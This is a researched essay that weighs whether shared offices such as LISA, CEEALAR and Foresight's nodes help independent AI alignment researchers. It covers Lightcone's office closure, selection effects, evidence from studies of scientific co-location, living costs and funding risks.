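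### Can someone without an employer still get in?

An earlier LISA membership page had a separate category for residents. LISA's *Membership overview* has only two categories, for organisations and for visitors. Visiting members can reserve a desk, but LISA says the category is partly meant for people who mainly work elsewhere and come in occasionally. An independent researcher can therefore join, but may not be able to work there every day. The office is busy, and LASR Labs plans to run its winter 2027 fellowship there.

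CEEALAR is the most open of the four to beginners. The application takes 30 to 60 minutes, and staff usually reply within two weeks, although they may wait until eight weeks before the requested arrival date to put together a balanced group. A first stay lasts up to six weeks. Residents can then apply for extensions of up to three months at a time, to a maximum of a year. Some also receive a stipend, depending on their finances and the importance of the project. Most people from abroad come without a visa or as ordinary visitors, and Britain normally lets visitors stay for no more than six months.

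Foresight Institute comes closest to solving the problems of income and isolation together. Its *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* offered free office space and computing even to people without a Foresight grant. Its autumn 2026 call for proposals, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, let individuals apply for a grant, a desk and computing on one form. Grants typically run from $30,000 to $100,000. Foresight strongly prefers people who will work at a hub in person and considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases.

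The offer suits only some alignment researchers. Foresight gives priority to projects that use AI as their main tool, on topics such as computing that individuals can own, cooperation between people and AI systems, and AI-driven biology. A mathematician working on the theory of agents would have trouble fitting these priorities. The call closed on 31 October and Foresight expects reviews to take about three months, so someone who applied on the last day can expect an answer around the end of January 2027.

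Independent researchers can apply to FAR.Labs, which FAR.AI runs in Berkeley. According to FAR.AI's *Programs*, visitors can stay free for up to four weeks, and longer memberships are priced to cover running costs.

### Why Lightcone closed its offices

Lightcone announced the closure in January 2023 and gave members eight weeks to find somewhere else. Habryka's main reason was that he no longer trusted the community the offices served. He had thought that helping people who worked on AI risk would generally do good, but he doubted this much more after FTX collapsed. He also worried that people concerned about AI risk had helped to found the leading AI companies and speed up their progress. This is an objection to growing the field at all, so a donor who thinks more alignment research is worthwhile has little reason to count it against offices.

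Ben Pace, who ran the offices with him, had complaints about offices in general. Once Lightcone had promised people desks, it had little room to experiment. Pace thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week there to notice problems. He also saw few new projects start there, except between people who already had a long history together. He thought members generally invested little in one another, though he named exceptions, including a series of mathematics talks by one member and exercises run by John Wentworth.

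Even so, when Pace imagined replacing the offices with frequent events and workshops, he included "perhaps a small office for independent alignment researchers". Before the closure he interviewed the leaders of three resident organisations and 13 other users, for about 45 minutes each. He came away more hopeful about building something similar later, because he had learned of benefits he hadn't known about, though he didn't say what they were.

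Lightcone's next project was Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley that mainly hosts events. Only 10 to 20 people work there permanently, including Lightcone's staff. Lightcone's *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* gives a typical price of $100 to $250 per person per day. Lightcone says charging has made its dealings with users less awkward and less sycophantic. But charging has also made the campus a poor replacement for a free desk, because twenty days a month at $100 a day would cost $2,000.

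### What the operators have measured

In a fundraising post, CEEALAR (2025) reported 66 grantees so far that year, a 106 per cent rise in productivity compared with what they would have done otherwise, and 89 per cent who thought a stay more impactful than a major effective altruism conference. The post gave no response rates, and the productivity figure depends on an estimate of how people would have worked elsewhere.

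Residents have to complete a survey before they leave, which should prevent the unanswered questionnaires that weaken the MATS alumni figures. But CEEALAR's *End of Stay Report* tells them that filling it in is one of the most important things they can do to help the centre thrive, and that it helps show funders the centre is effective. Someone who has just had several months of cheap housing would find it hard to give a low score.

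The longer-term figures are rougher. CEEALAR's *Celebrating 2023* says that 80 per cent of alumni who answered a survey worked in effective altruism, most of them on AI safety, but doesn't say how many were asked. Colbourn (2025), in *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof*, includes an estimate that the operations manager posted on his behalf, with an apology for the lack of concrete data. By that estimate, at least half of the roughly 200 past guests whom staff knew something about were still working in the movement's cause areas, and at least a third of those could not have done so without CEEALAR. That makes about 33 people, or one in six of the 200.

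The organisers of ML4Good UK, which runs AI safety bootcamps, met at CEEALAR, and one of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organisation. Pace rarely saw new partnerships like this in Berkeley, but it is the only well-described collaboration from several years of CEEALAR guests.

LISA lists papers by people who worked mainly from its office, and employers that hired its residents, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Safety Institute. Without the number of residents who looked for jobs, these examples don't show what share found them. Many people at LISA are there for a fellowship. LASR Labs reports that 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but they had supervisors and a project as well as office space.

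### The people who get desks were promising already

LISA mainly admits residents with a record of good safety research or a convincing reference. Such people are more likely to publish and find jobs whether or not they work in a shared office. Suppose 50 strong applicants each have an 80 per cent chance of finding a research job within a year, and 50 weaker ones each have a 20 per cent chance. If an office admits only the strong group, about 40 of its 50 members will find jobs, compared with about 10 of the 50 applicants it refused, even if the office has no effect.

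Admission rules can also keep out the people with the most to gain from colleagues, such as beginners who know nobody. Fox and colleagues argue that individuals working alone are less productive, and conclude that support should mostly go to those who already have mentors or collaborators, or who have an exceptional record. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting desks, but such beginners will find it hard to qualify.

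*Applications open* says that CEEALAR backs people with potential as well as those with accomplishments, because it makes the most difference for people who could not otherwise do the work. Its results should therefore depend less on residents' past success. But staff still choose whom to admit, and they extend stays partly based on progress, so comparing people who stayed a year with people who left after six weeks would mostly show that staff keep those who are doing well.

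An office with more suitable applicants than desks could learn much more about whether it helps by choosing among the borderline applicants by lottery, then contacting both those it accepted and those it turned down a year later. CEEALAR planned to follow up with its alumni after 6, 12 and 24 months. It would have a comparison group if it also followed up with the people it had turned down.

### What happens when scientists move closer together

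Researchers have found ways around the selection problem in other sciences. Christian Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied laboratories on the Jussieu campus in Paris, which had to move during asbestos removal. Limited space strongly influenced which laboratories ended up near each other, so scientists had less freedom to choose neighbours they already wanted to work with.

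Being in the same place made two laboratories 3.5 times as likely to collaborate on research. The effect came mostly from pairs that would otherwise have had more difficulty finding each other, and independent researchers usually have similar difficulty finding collaborators. Collaboration did not suffer when neighbouring laboratories later moved apart.

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment at Harvard Medical School that randomly assigned researchers interested in a grant competition to 90-minute sessions where they shared information about their work. Being in the same session made a pair 75 per cent more likely to apply for a grant together. The researchers already worked for the same institution, so having colleagues nearby had not been enough to introduce them.

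How many collaborations such effects add depends on how common collaboration already is. An office with 100 members has 4,950 possible pairs. If one pair in a thousand would have worked together anyway, that is about five collaborations. A 75 per cent increase would raise the number to about nine, and multiplying it by 3.5 would raise it to about 17.

Pace's impression that few new projects began at Lightcone doesn't contradict these studies. He had nothing to compare the number with, and many of the members probably knew each other already. The Harvard result suggests that an office should arrange introductions instead of relying on members to meet over lunch. But both studies are about scientists with posts at established institutions, and neither followed people whose income could stop in six months. They make it likely that an office helps independent researchers find collaborators, but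 provide much less evidence on whether it helps them stay in the field.

### Expensive cities

Berkeley, San Francisco and London are expensive places to live, and a researcher who moves to one of them for a free desk worth $10,000 a year loses money if their rent rises by more than that. A higher cost of living also makes a grant application less competitive if the fund compares costs, as the LTFF did.

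LISA's founders argue that a London office lets people avoid a more difficult move to the San Francisco Bay Area. Many British and European researchers can't or don't want to go there because of visas, partners or family. London also has offices of the leading AI companies and the government's AI institute, so researchers can meet possible employers there.

Cheaper sites exist, but they have trouble raising money. On Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* page, an office for "frugal" AI safety researchers in Serbia, which has favourable visa rules for Chinese and Russian citizens, had raised $10,500. A proposed coworking space in Chile had raised nothing. Foresight Institute has added a partner site in Cape Town.

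Distance is also a drawback. Austin Chen of Manifund donated to CEEALAR but complained that Blackpool was too far away for people from the Bay Area to visit, and another donor wished it were near a major American airport. David Moss, who used to live in Blackpool, said he would rather live there than in London even if the costs were the same. But he was talking about daily life, and a researcher who needs introductions to funders may have to travel to get them.

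Remote groups cost almost nothing and suit people who can't move, but they seem less effective at introducing people. Richard Möhn had an online writing group and still lost his funding. The Paris study suggests a compromise, because collaborations there survived when neighbours moved apart. A researcher could spend four free weeks at FAR.Labs, meet people, and then keep working with them online from somewhere cheap.

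### Similar people with similar views

Habryka wrote in 2022 that many alignment researchers had found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social environment, and that some reported better ideas after getting away from it. He added that he didn't know whether the evidence would bear this out. Catalini's results give the worry some support, since laboratories that shared a site became more similar in their topics and in the papers they cited, though some of that similarity comes from researchers learning from each other.

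Admissions pose a more specific danger. Pace said that in the offices' last year he chose people mostly by whether they were in good standing with the movement, for example because they had major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Habryka gave in to pressure to keep out interesting people who were slightly awkward socially, and later thought this was probably a terrible mistake. Under rules like these, a researcher whose ideas the main funders dislike can miss out on both a grant and a place in the office.

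LISA says it supports a wide range of research agendas and guards against groupthink. But leaders of its member organisations sit on the board that helps decide admissions, and they may well prefer work they recognise. Still, someone working alone can also get stuck in a narrow set of ideas, with nobody to point it out.

### When the desk and the stipend have the same donor

Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants paid for LISA's first six months, and both also funded individual researchers. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) lists three grants to LISA totaling about $3.2 million. According to Manifund, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave more than six times as much to AI safety in 2025 as Longview Philanthropy, another large funder. If Coefficient cut its spending sharply, some researchers could lose their stipend and their office in the same year.

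Membership fees make an office less dependent on donors, especially when companies and universities pay them. Independent researchers usually pay out of their grants, so their fees may come from the same donors. In early 2025, LISA had individual researchers affiliated with more than 50 outside organisations and universities, though it was also looking for a chief executive with experience raising money from Open Philanthropy and similar funders.

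A shared office can also stay funded for longer than the researchers who use it. One of Open Philanthropy's grants to LISA covered two years, four times as long as a typical solo grant. A researcher whose grant isn't renewed in the first of those years may still have a desk and colleagues while looking for money, if LISA doesn't need the fee.

CEEALAR has found it hard to do without large donors. Guests and alumni supplied about 7 per cent of its funding in 2023, and by late 2025 it got 16 per cent from sources other than institutions. It then had enough money to last about four months. It reported a gap of £330,000 for 2026, but the same appeal gave its full budget as £270,000, so the exact shortfall is unclear. Its Manifund appeal had raised $3,226 towards a goal of $150,000. CEEALAR still invites applications for stays of up to a year, but a researcher who plans to live there between grants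 should ask how many months of funding it has left.
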